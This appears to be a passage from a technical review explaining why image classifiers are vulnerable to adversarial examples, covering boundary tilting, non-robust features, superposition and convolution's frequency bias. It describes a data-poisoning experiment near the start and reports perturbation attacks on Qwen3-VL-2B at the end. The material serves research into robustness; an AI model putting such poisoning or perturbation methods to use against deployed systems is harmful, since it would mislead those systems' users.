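A convolutional network is harder to modify in this way because its small filters have too few weights to tilt much. Tanay and colleagues therefore altered the training data. They built a faint signal from the principal components that account for the last 0.5% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images, added it to some of the training images, and gave those images a chosen label. Corrupting only 0.1% of the training images was enough for the signal to control the network's predictions on test images. When they corrupted half of the training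 images, accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

These experiments show that a classifier can be highly accurate and still extremely vulnerable in low-variance directions, and that convolutional networks can learn to use such directions. Because the vulnerability was introduced deliberately in each case, the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces the same weights.

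### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, describe how ordinary training can leave weight in unused directions without overfitting. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights of a linear classifier by adding multiples of the training inputs. If every training input is zero in some direction, these changes are also zero in that direction, so the weight there keeps its initial value, which is random in most networks. The same argument applies to each neuron in the first layer of a network.

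Their theorems concern networks with one layer of m ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. The training data lie exactly in a linear subspace, a flat region through the origin, which leaves r of the d input directions unused. Only the first layer learns, starting from the standard initial variance of 1/d. At an input in the subspace that activates k of the neurons, the slope of the output in the unused directions is then at least

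√(kr / (2md))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−r/16). For example, if half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, the slope is at least 0.35. It grows with the share of unused directions, so data that fill fewer dimensions leave the network more exposed.

Neurons may switch on or off as the input is perturbed, so a steep slope does not prove that a small perturbation will succeed. A second theorem accounts for this switching and shows that a single direction, perpendicular to all the data, can reverse the answer for every input in the subspace. The proof needs far more unused directions than neurons, with r at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With 784 input dimensions, that allows at most three neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof method.

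Two remedies follow from this argument. The first is to start with smaller weights, so that less weight remains in the unused directions. Reducing the initial standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers the slope in those directions to at most 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 784 inputs. The second is ℓ2 regularisation, which multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.0001, these weights shrink to 37% of their initial size after 10,000 steps.

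Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST digits reduced to their first 32 principal components. The distance to the boundary increased for attacks in the unused directions and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed for attacks within the 32 components.

Real images lie only approximately in a subspace. The first 153 of 784 principal components hold 95% of the variance in MNIST, as do the first 216 of 3,072 in CIFAR-10, but many of the remaining components also have a little variance. Training changes the weights in these low-variance directions slowly, and the theorems do not cover this case. The mechanism fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that trained networks tend to revert to their initial properties away from the training examples.

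### Evidence from deep networks

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured the distance from training images to a trained network's decision boundary while allowing changes only along selected principal components. With the low-variance components beyond about the 1,000th, the measured distances increased and the search often failed to find the boundary within the permitted range. This is weak evidence against the prediction that, if only variance mattered, the boundary would be nearest in the directions of lowest variance. It is weak because a failed search does not show where the boundary is. Mouton draws no conclusions about those components.

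Mouton's main result fits the tilting view better. Distances measured along the first few components were a good guide to which networks would do well on test images, and a much better one than unrestricted distances. This is what one would expect if a boundary can move close to the data in some directions without affecting accuracy much.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approach the question from the opposite side. They ask how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to a class. They start from images of random pixels and change each one until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They then calculate the variance λᵢ of the resulting images along each principal component and combine the variances into an effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio:

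(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The ratio is 1 if all the variance is in one direction and d if it is equal in every direction. It is about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that a standard convolutional network accepts as members of that class. For ImageNet, the figures are about 20 and more than 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

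A ratio of 3,060 implies an almost flat spectrum, in which the variances along different components differ from their average by only about 6%. The accepted images therefore have nearly the same power at every spatial frequency, whereas the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency. Most of the accepted images look like noise to a person. The images that CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, accepted for a string of random letters were as varied as those it accepted for "a photo of a bedroom".

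Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had a lower participation ratio. The most robust had a ratio of about 250, still far above that of natural images. They argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of the input space, so every image lies close to it. Their simplified model replaces the region with a randomly placed ellipsoid, whose typical distance from a random image falls from about 22 when it has few dimensions to about 7 when it has all 3,072. The model matches the direction of the effect but not its size, since even the shorter distance is several times the largest perturbation in the usual robustness test, 1.7.

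The measurements also do not establish whether high dimension causes vulnerability or results from it. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If the boundary is close, the sample needs little change and keeps nearly all of this variation, so the participation ratio will be high. Dimension also cannot explain why one linear classifier is more vulnerable than another. A linear classifier confidently assigns to a class all inputs on one side of a hyperplane, and this region has the full number of dimensions whether or not the boundary is tilted.

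### Adversarial examples among natural inputs

Low-variance directions cannot account for every adversarial example. Mouton describes an experiment in which Stutz and colleagues used an image-generating network to approximate the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly occur. Adversarial examples typically lay outside this set, but some lay within it, and Stutz and colleagues regarded those as ordinary classification errors. The experiment by Melamed and colleagues gives similar evidence, since removing leftover weight did almost nothing to stop attacks within the 32 principal components.

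Attacks restricted to high-variance components may need larger changes. When Mouton restricted perturbations of CIFAR-10 photographs this way, the images on the decision boundary were visibly different from the originals, often with important parts darkened or erased. Unrestricted perturbations of the same photographs were invisible.

A direction with little variance may also be the one that separates the classes. Mouton gives an example in which one feature is always 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the remaining features have a standard deviation of 10 and carry no information about the class. An accurate linear classifier has to rely on the feature that varies least. In the two-feature example above, the difference between the features also has little variance but helps predict the class. If natural images contain many directions like this, a classifier that uses them has learned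 real patterns in the data, even though an attacker can easily reverse them. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features.

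## The view that classifiers use weak but real predictive features

One view is that many adversarial perturbations work by reversing non-robust features, which are weak but predictive. If so, correcting fitting errors will not make a classifier robust. Tanay and Griffin, by contrast, attribute the most severe vulnerability to overfitting.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple case in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

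- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. In their main example, p = 0.95.
- Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number. Within each class, the weak features are independent.

Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The average therefore predicts the label better than the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

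Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the rule's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The change is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1, and it is too small to reverse the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

No classifier can avoid this problem, because the attack gives the weak features the same distribution they naturally have in the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature indicates its true class looks just like a natural input from the other class whose strong feature indicates the wrong class. Any classifier that labels the natural input correctly therefore mislabels the attacked one.

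To turn this into a bound, let r be the error rate on natural inputs whose strong feature is right, and s the error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. The overall error rate is δ = pr + (1 − p)s. Under attack, the classifier is right exactly where it would have been wrong on the matching natural input, so

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)r + ps ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on natural inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound also holds for nonlinear classifiers, and more training data does not change it.

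Adversarial training removes the weak features. In a linear classifier, a weight w on a weak feature adds wη to the average of y·f(x), but an attacker can subtract wε. Since ε is larger than η, the weight lowers the average under attack, so training sets it to zero. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate, with or without an attack, for any ε below 1.

The model depends on the weak features being independent within each class. If every pair of them had a correlation of 0.01, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and its accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 62%. Neighbouring pixels are far more correlated than that. If images contain a lot of weak information, it is probably in combinations of pixels that cancel the shared variation, such as differences between neighbouring pixels.

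### Telling 5s from 7s

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished MNIST 5s from 7s, where an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the argument above, a pixel should help a robust classifier only if the average of y times its value has a magnitude of at least about ε. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly related to the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose relation to it fell below a threshold.

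On the training digits, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 98.4% without an attack and 13.7% under attack. The adversarially trained classifier's was 94.1% without an attack and 76.1% under attack. Its reported test accuracies, 70.1% on unchanged digits and 74.7% under attack, cannot both be correct. The attacker can leave any digit unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot be higher than accuracy on unchanged digits.

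They also ranked the pixels by how strongly each was related to the label and trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the top ones. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Beyond a certain number, extra pixels made it more accurate but less robust, as the model predicts.

Some of the weight on weak pixels may have come from chance. Tsipras and colleagues point out that in a finite sample, a useless pixel will usually seem slightly related to the label. The ordinary classifier also did worse on test digits (92.1%) than on training digits, which suggests some overfitting. The experiment shows that classifiers use weakly predictive pixels, but it doesn't measure how much real information those pixels carry.

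### Learning from images with the wrong labels

A direct test is to check whether a classifier can learn the true classes from adversarial perturbations alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this with deep convolutional networks:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, which is less than 1% of the brightness range per value if spread evenly.
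3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a cat now had the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

One version used a randomly chosen target class. The other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". Both versions were repeated with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

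| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would label every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. The new network instead scored more than four times chance on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained information that a network can use to recognize real deer.

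With random targets, some of the accuracy could instead come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. Even a faint trace of one would be informative, because the visible content of an image no longer has any relation to its label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier restricted to these features and trained on the random-target images reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing. The true leakage could be larger, because the test used only linear features. The same kind of classifier reached only 6.8% after training on the fixed-target images, so leakage does not explain the fixed-target result, as Goh acknowledges.

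Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They used the last layer before classification in an adversarially trained network, which holds the features that the network uses. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until this layer responded as it did to the training image. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. Any feature that the robust network ignored should then have been unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

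| Training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain mostly robust features. But the network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, so either the procedure left some non-robust features in the data or such features are not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

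### How covariance enters

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f of the input that gives a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if it stays positive after the attacker has changed every input in the worst way. For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a formula for this quantity. Let a be the feature's weights, and assume that the inputs have a mean of zero. The standard deviation of a·x over natural inputs is ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa), so the scaled feature is a·x/‖a‖_Σ. An attacker with budget ε can lower y times a·x by ε‖a‖∗, and so

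robust usefulness = E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label. The second compares the largest change an attacker can make to the feature with how much the feature naturally varies. Covariance affects the second term through this natural variation.

The earlier pair of neighbouring pixels, with a correlation of 0.9, has a variance of 1.9 in the direction of their sum and 0.1 in the direction of their difference. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 has an effect of 0.2/√1.9 ≈ 0.15 on the sum and 0.2/√0.1 ≈ 0.63 on the difference. To stay useful under attack, the difference must therefore have a correlation with the label above 0.63, while the sum needs one above only 0.15. If the pixels were uncorrelated, both thresholds would be 0.2. Positive correlation makes features that add pixels more robust and features that subtract them less robust.

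The formula also shows how the averaging in Tsipras and colleagues' model works. These are the values for 10,000 weak features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06:

| Feature | Correlation with label | Attacker's effect | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak features | 0.95 | 1.90 | −0.95 |

Averaging makes the weak features highly predictive because the noise cancels, but it increases the attacker's effect just as much.

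Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, and plotted each principal component of the images by its usefulness and robustness. For an ℓ2 attacker, a component's robustness is the standard deviation of the images along it. High-frequency components were both less useful and less robust, and no single component was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh obtained a useful but non-robust feature by adding up all the components below a robustness threshold, giving each the sign that agreed with the label. In this task, at least, the useful information in low-variance directions was spread over many of them.

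A second way to construct a feature that meets the definition reveals a flaw in it. Suppose a robust feature has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and we add to it ten times a component that has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the class. The correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.896, but a perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can now change the feature by 1.0, so its robust usefulness is negative. Under the definition, this is a useful non-robust feature, but it is actually a good feature with a meaningless one mixed in, much like the weights of a tilted classifier.

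Ilyas and colleagues replied that their fixed-target experiment rules out this explanation for the accuracy they found. If the perturbations had changed only the meaningless part, the useful part would still have matched the visible image. The new network would then have learned to connect the useful part with the wrong label and failed on the test set. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that a better definition is needed.

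Their paper also shows what adversarial training does to covariance. Two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ with the same covariance Σ, and the classifier estimates both from the data. Ordinary training gives the weights Σ⁻¹μ, like the most accurate rule in the earlier two-feature example. Robust training against a sufficiently small ℓ2 budget still learns the true μ, but it replaces the variance v along each principal component with

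v/2 + t + √(tv + v²/4)

where t is zero without an attacker and tends to grow with the budget. In the two-feature example, with a correlation of 0.95, the variances are 1.95 and 0.05. If t = 0.1, they become 2.15 and 0.20. The small variance quadruples and the large one hardly changes, so the classifier relies much less on the low-variance direction. Its weights go from (2.46, −1.54) to (0.92, −0.08). Accuracy falls from 86.6% to 84.5%, while the distance from the class mean to the boundary more than doubles, from 0.42 to 0.93.

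Ilyas and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. They measure damage by how improbable the attacked input is under the fitted distributions, and this measure does not depend on μ. The result therefore links correlation to vulnerability, but it does not show that the exploited directions help predict the class.

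### Directions that serve both accuracy and attack

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, compared the directions that convolutional networks use for classification with those that attacks use. For each class, they moved images of other classes to the class's decision boundary and measured how sharply the boundary curved in each direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. Along the few directions in which it curved strongly, the class score changed in much the same way regardless of the starting image. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a photograph of a deer made one network label it "frog".

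They then kept only the parts of the images along selected directions. In many cases, the networks could still classify images using a fairly small number of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions were of little use. Several standard attacks concentrated their perturbations in the same curved directions. Attacks needed larger perturbations when restricted to directions that contributed little to classification.

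If the two sets of directions overlap, compressing images to remove adversarial perturbations should also remove useful information. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels per side, then enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. The share of its answers changed by perturbations made for the original network fell from 100% to 42%, but rose to 88% when the perturbations were made ten times larger. The norm of these larger perturbations was still only about 1.5% of the norm of the images.

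This supports the claim that accuracy and vulnerability are connected, but less strongly than the fixed-target experiment does. Some directions in a group can predict the class while others are merely sensitive, and keeping or removing the whole group does not separate the two kinds. Jetley and colleagues also started from the network's own decision boundary, so some overlap with the attack directions was to be expected.

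### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples do not contain useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a task in which every pixel of an image is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise of up to 0.1. A linear classifier that averages the pixels can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on 10,000 images with 10% of the labels reversed, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse the network's prediction on almost every test image.

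The data have no non-robust features in any ordinary sense, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. Tanay and Griffin had shown the same effect with a linear classifier and images with uninformative labels.

Nakkiran also found perturbations of real photographs that contain no useful features. The method attacks one CIFAR-10 network while leaving unchanged the predictions of ten others trained separately on the same task. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The results below are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

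| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the perturbed images, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the perturbed images, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it is the next class in the list, such as "deer" for a cat. With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned almost nothing except this visible pattern.

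Networks are therefore vulnerable in ways unrelated to useful features. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that useful features would still make networks vulnerable even if there were no fitting errors. They also argued that the low transfer rate supported their view. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation of those features should fool both, while a perturbation that exploits one network's own errors should fool only that network. They had already found that architectures that learned more from the fixed-target images were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original network.

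### Superposition

A more recent explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular to one another. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. On natural inputs most features are inactive, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

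In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features sparser, the networks stored more of them per dimension and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

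Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different levels of robustness. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. They reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since adversarial training might simplify the activity in other ways.

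Superposition is also compatible with the fixed-target result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. The superposition account differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues on whether fragility is a property of the feature itself or of how a network represents it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

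Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which the true class is always known. Each input is a list of values between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and each value counts as evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has two linear layers with a narrow layer between them, so it is a linear classifier whose class weights must fit into a limited number of dimensions.

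With as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to change the network's answer without changing the correct answer failed, because the network used only the relevant evidence. With fewer dimensions, evidence for unrelated classes also affects the decision. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 is at (1, 1)/√2, an ℓ2 attack that pushes an input from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is at (1, −1)/√2, the same attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 times as much as the evidence for class 1. Both networks compress the inputs into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone does not determine which attack works, but it does affect how often attacks succeed. With two dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1%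 for eight.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the inputs shape the arrangement of class directions. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights under each of three conditions. In the first, the evidence for different classes was independent. In the second, it was correlated in pairs. In the third, all the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together. They then compared the angles between class directions in every pair of networks and tested whether attacks on one network also fooled the other.

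| Correlation between inputs | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Their explanation is that networks arrange features that are often active together so that those features interfere with each other as little as possible. Without correlations, many arrangements work equally well, and each network ends up with a different one. Strong correlations leave only one good arrangement, apart from rotations, and rotating all the directions together does not change the best attack. The experiment shows that correlations influence which perturbations work and how widely they transfer, but not whether correlated inputs make an individual network easier to attack.

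Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the classification step in image classifiers. They then used the angles between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For a convolutional ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.80 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.33 when it had ten. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it was 0.89 and 0.16. These predictions rely on correlations between the network's internal representations of the classes, not between pixels.

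Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions did little to protect the transformer, however. Its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, although the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Interference in the last layer helps predict what an attack looks like, but it cannot be the main reason this network is vulnerable. Interference between features in earlier layers could still contribute.

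## The view that convolution creates its own weaknesses

Convolution suits images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the same local pattern can appear anywhere. On one view, convolution also determines where an image classifier is weak, because it biases the learned weights towards particular spatial frequencies and makes the classifier ignore position, which can bring the decision boundary closer to the images.

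### Why convolution favours a few frequencies

Many weight vectors can separate the same training examples, and an architecture's implicit bias is its tendency to lead training to a particular one. Gunasekar and colleagues compared this bias in linear convolutional networks, whose filters were as wide as the input, and in fully connected linear networks, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer.

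In the fully connected network, training converges on the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Depth makes no difference. In a convolutional network with L layers, training instead tends to minimise

|β̂₁|^(2/L) + |β̂₂|^(2/L) + … + |β̂_d|^(2/L)

under the same condition, where |β̂ₖ| is the strength of frequency k in the weights.

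The exponent comes from the way convolution combines filters. Passing an image through two filters multiplies their strengths at each frequency, so with two layers |β̂ₖ| is a product uₖvₖ. Gradient descent tends to keep the sum of the squared parameters small, and this sum is the same whether we add over pixels or over frequencies. For a given product, uₖ² + vₖ² has its minimum, 2|β̂ₖ|, when the two factors are equal. Gradient descent therefore tends to keep the sum of the frequency strengths small, rather than the sum of their squares. With L layers, each factor is |β̂ₖ|^(1/L), and squaring it gives the exponent 2/L.

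Such a sum is lowest when the strength is concentrated at a few frequencies. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have length 1, so training a fully connected network favors neither. The first has a strength of ½ at each of four frequencies, and the second has a strength of 1 at a single frequency. The sum is therefore 2 for the first vector and 1 for the second in a two-layer convolutional network, and about 2.5 and 1 in a three-layer one.

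This preference affects the boundary distance. Suppose the positive class contains only the image x = (2, 1, 1, 0) and the negative class only −x. The fully connected network learns weights proportional to x, so the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is √6 ≈ 2.45. The two-layer convolutional network puts all its weight on the frequency at which x is strongest, here zero (no stripes). It learns the weights (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which reduce the distance to 2.

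The fully connected network already maximises the ℓ2 distance of the nearest training example from the decision boundary, so the convolutional network cannot exceed it on this measure. The convolutional network does better against an attacker whose budget limits the strength of each frequency separately, with a distance of 2 compared with 1.36 for the fully connected network.

The theorem assumes that a linear classifier can separate the training examples, that the loss falls to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. It does not determine which frequencies receive the most weight. In the example, the lowest frequency did because the image was strongest there. Natural images are also strongest at low frequencies, so this bias alone is no reason to expect high-frequency weights.

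### What narrow filters change

Practical networks use filters only a few pixels wide. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that such filters push the learned weights towards high frequencies. They start from the Fourier uncertainty principle, which says that a pattern occupying few pixels must spread over many frequencies. In a row of four pixels, the filter (1, 1, 1, 1) spans the whole row and responds only to overall brightness, which is the zero frequency. The narrower filter (1, 1, 0, 0) has half of its power at other frequencies, and (1, 0, 0, 0) has three-quarters.

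They also state a theorem that narrower filters raise the high-frequency share of the combined convolutional weights. The uncertainty principle cannot establish this, because it equally prevents a narrow filter from containing only high frequencies. The last step of the proof, which limits the low-frequency share of the combined filters to the product of their separate shares, also fails in simple cases. For example, the filter (1, 1, 0, 0) has half its power at zero frequency, so the proof's limit for applying it twice would be a quarter. But applying it twice is equivalent to applying (1, 2, 1, 0), which has two-thirds of its power at zero frequency. Their evidence for a bias towards high frequencies is therefore experimental.

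Those experiments used linear and nonlinear networks with one or three hidden layers, mostly on CIFAR-10. With full-width filters, the weights of the linear networks were indeed sparser in frequency. Their frequency strengths summed to about 1,600 with one hidden layer and 1,420 with three, compared with about 2,200 for fully connected networks of either depth. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because it requires the classifier to separate the training images, and linear classifiers with about 41% test accuracy almost certainly have not done so. With narrow filters, the sparsity disappeared, and the sum rose to 2,620 with one hidden layer and 2,390 with three.

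Ortega Caro and colleagues then varied the filter size from 3 by 3 to 32 by 32 pixels on greyscale images. Smaller filters put a larger share of the weights' power at high frequencies, and the difference grew with depth. They also trained locally connected networks, which have equally narrow filters but separate weights at every position. These networks had less high-frequency power, especially the deeper ones, so the shift toward high frequencies requires weight sharing as well as narrow filters.

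In the most direct test, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern to every training and test image, with a different pattern for each class, and confined it to one band of frequencies. They scaled the pattern to the natural strength of the band, so the high-frequency version was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one. A classifier that does not use the pattern has an accuracy of about 41%. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

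| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Convolutional, narrow filters | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All four networks compute linear functions, and the fully connected one could represent any function the narrow-filter network learned, so the differences must come from training. This is strong evidence that narrow shared filters make weak high-frequency signals easier to learn, at least in deeper networks. With one hidden layer, the narrow-filter network reached only 53.6% on the high-frequency pattern.

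Perturbations for the narrow-filter networks also had more high-frequency power than those for the other designs. But the spectra of weights and perturbations were only weakly correlated (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks), possibly because an ℓ∞ attack uses the signs of the weights but not their sizes, which changes the spectrum.

Vision transformers have almost no convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three of them to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stopped training a ResNet18 at a similar accuracy. The transformers' adversarial perturbations had more of their power at low frequencies than the ResNet18's, and larger patches strengthened the effect. The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a kind of convolution. When each patch had its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies.

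Moving the weakness to lower frequencies did not remove it. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against every design, including the transformers. These success rates are too close to 100% to rank the designs, so some might still be more robust than others to smaller perturbations.

### What the images contribute

The statistics of natural images could also explain high-frequency perturbations. The power of these images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so in an image 32 pixels wide, a pattern with 16 cycles has about 1/256 of the power of a pattern with one cycle, and its strength typically varies about a sixteenth as much from image to image. High-frequency patterns are thus low-variance directions, and boundary tilting could make a classifier vulnerable to them even without convolution.

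There are also more high-frequency patterns than low-frequency ones. In a two-dimensional image, roughly three-quarters of all patterns lie in the upper half of the frequency range. A perturbation whose power is spread evenly across all patterns would therefore have most of its power there, so a perturbation's high-frequency share is informative only when compared with this baseline.

The comparisons by Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that both the images and the architecture affect the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, different architectures trained on the same images had perturbations with different spectra, so the images alone cannot explain the result. On MNIST, whose digits contain little useful high-frequency information, the spectra did not differ between architectures. As a single ResNet18 trained, successful perturbations were at first large and mostly low-frequency,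 then became smaller and shifted to higher frequencies. Narrow filters seem to make high-frequency patterns easier to learn, but a network uses those patterns only if they help predict the class.

The filters also adapt to the correlations in the images, as Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) found in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 images with a random 90% of the pixel values set to zero, which breaks up the patterns among neighbouring pixels. The filters in the first layer then had large weights only at the centre, so they did little more than pass on scaled copies of the image. The network still correctly classified 81.1% of images with 90% of the values removed, compared with 93.9% for a network trained and tested on intact images.

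Hosseini and colleagues reported that networks trained on images with missing pixels were also harder to attack. But the defence dropped pixels at test time too, and the attacker could not know which ones, so the result does not show that the change in the filters made the networks robust.

### Changing the frequency without gaining much robustness

If vulnerability depended on high frequencies, attacks restricted to low frequencies should fail. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Representations* on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They attacked 400 multiple-choice questions with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and restricted some of the perturbations to one part of the spectrum.

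| Perturbation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 79.0% |
| High frequencies only | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted | 81.3% |

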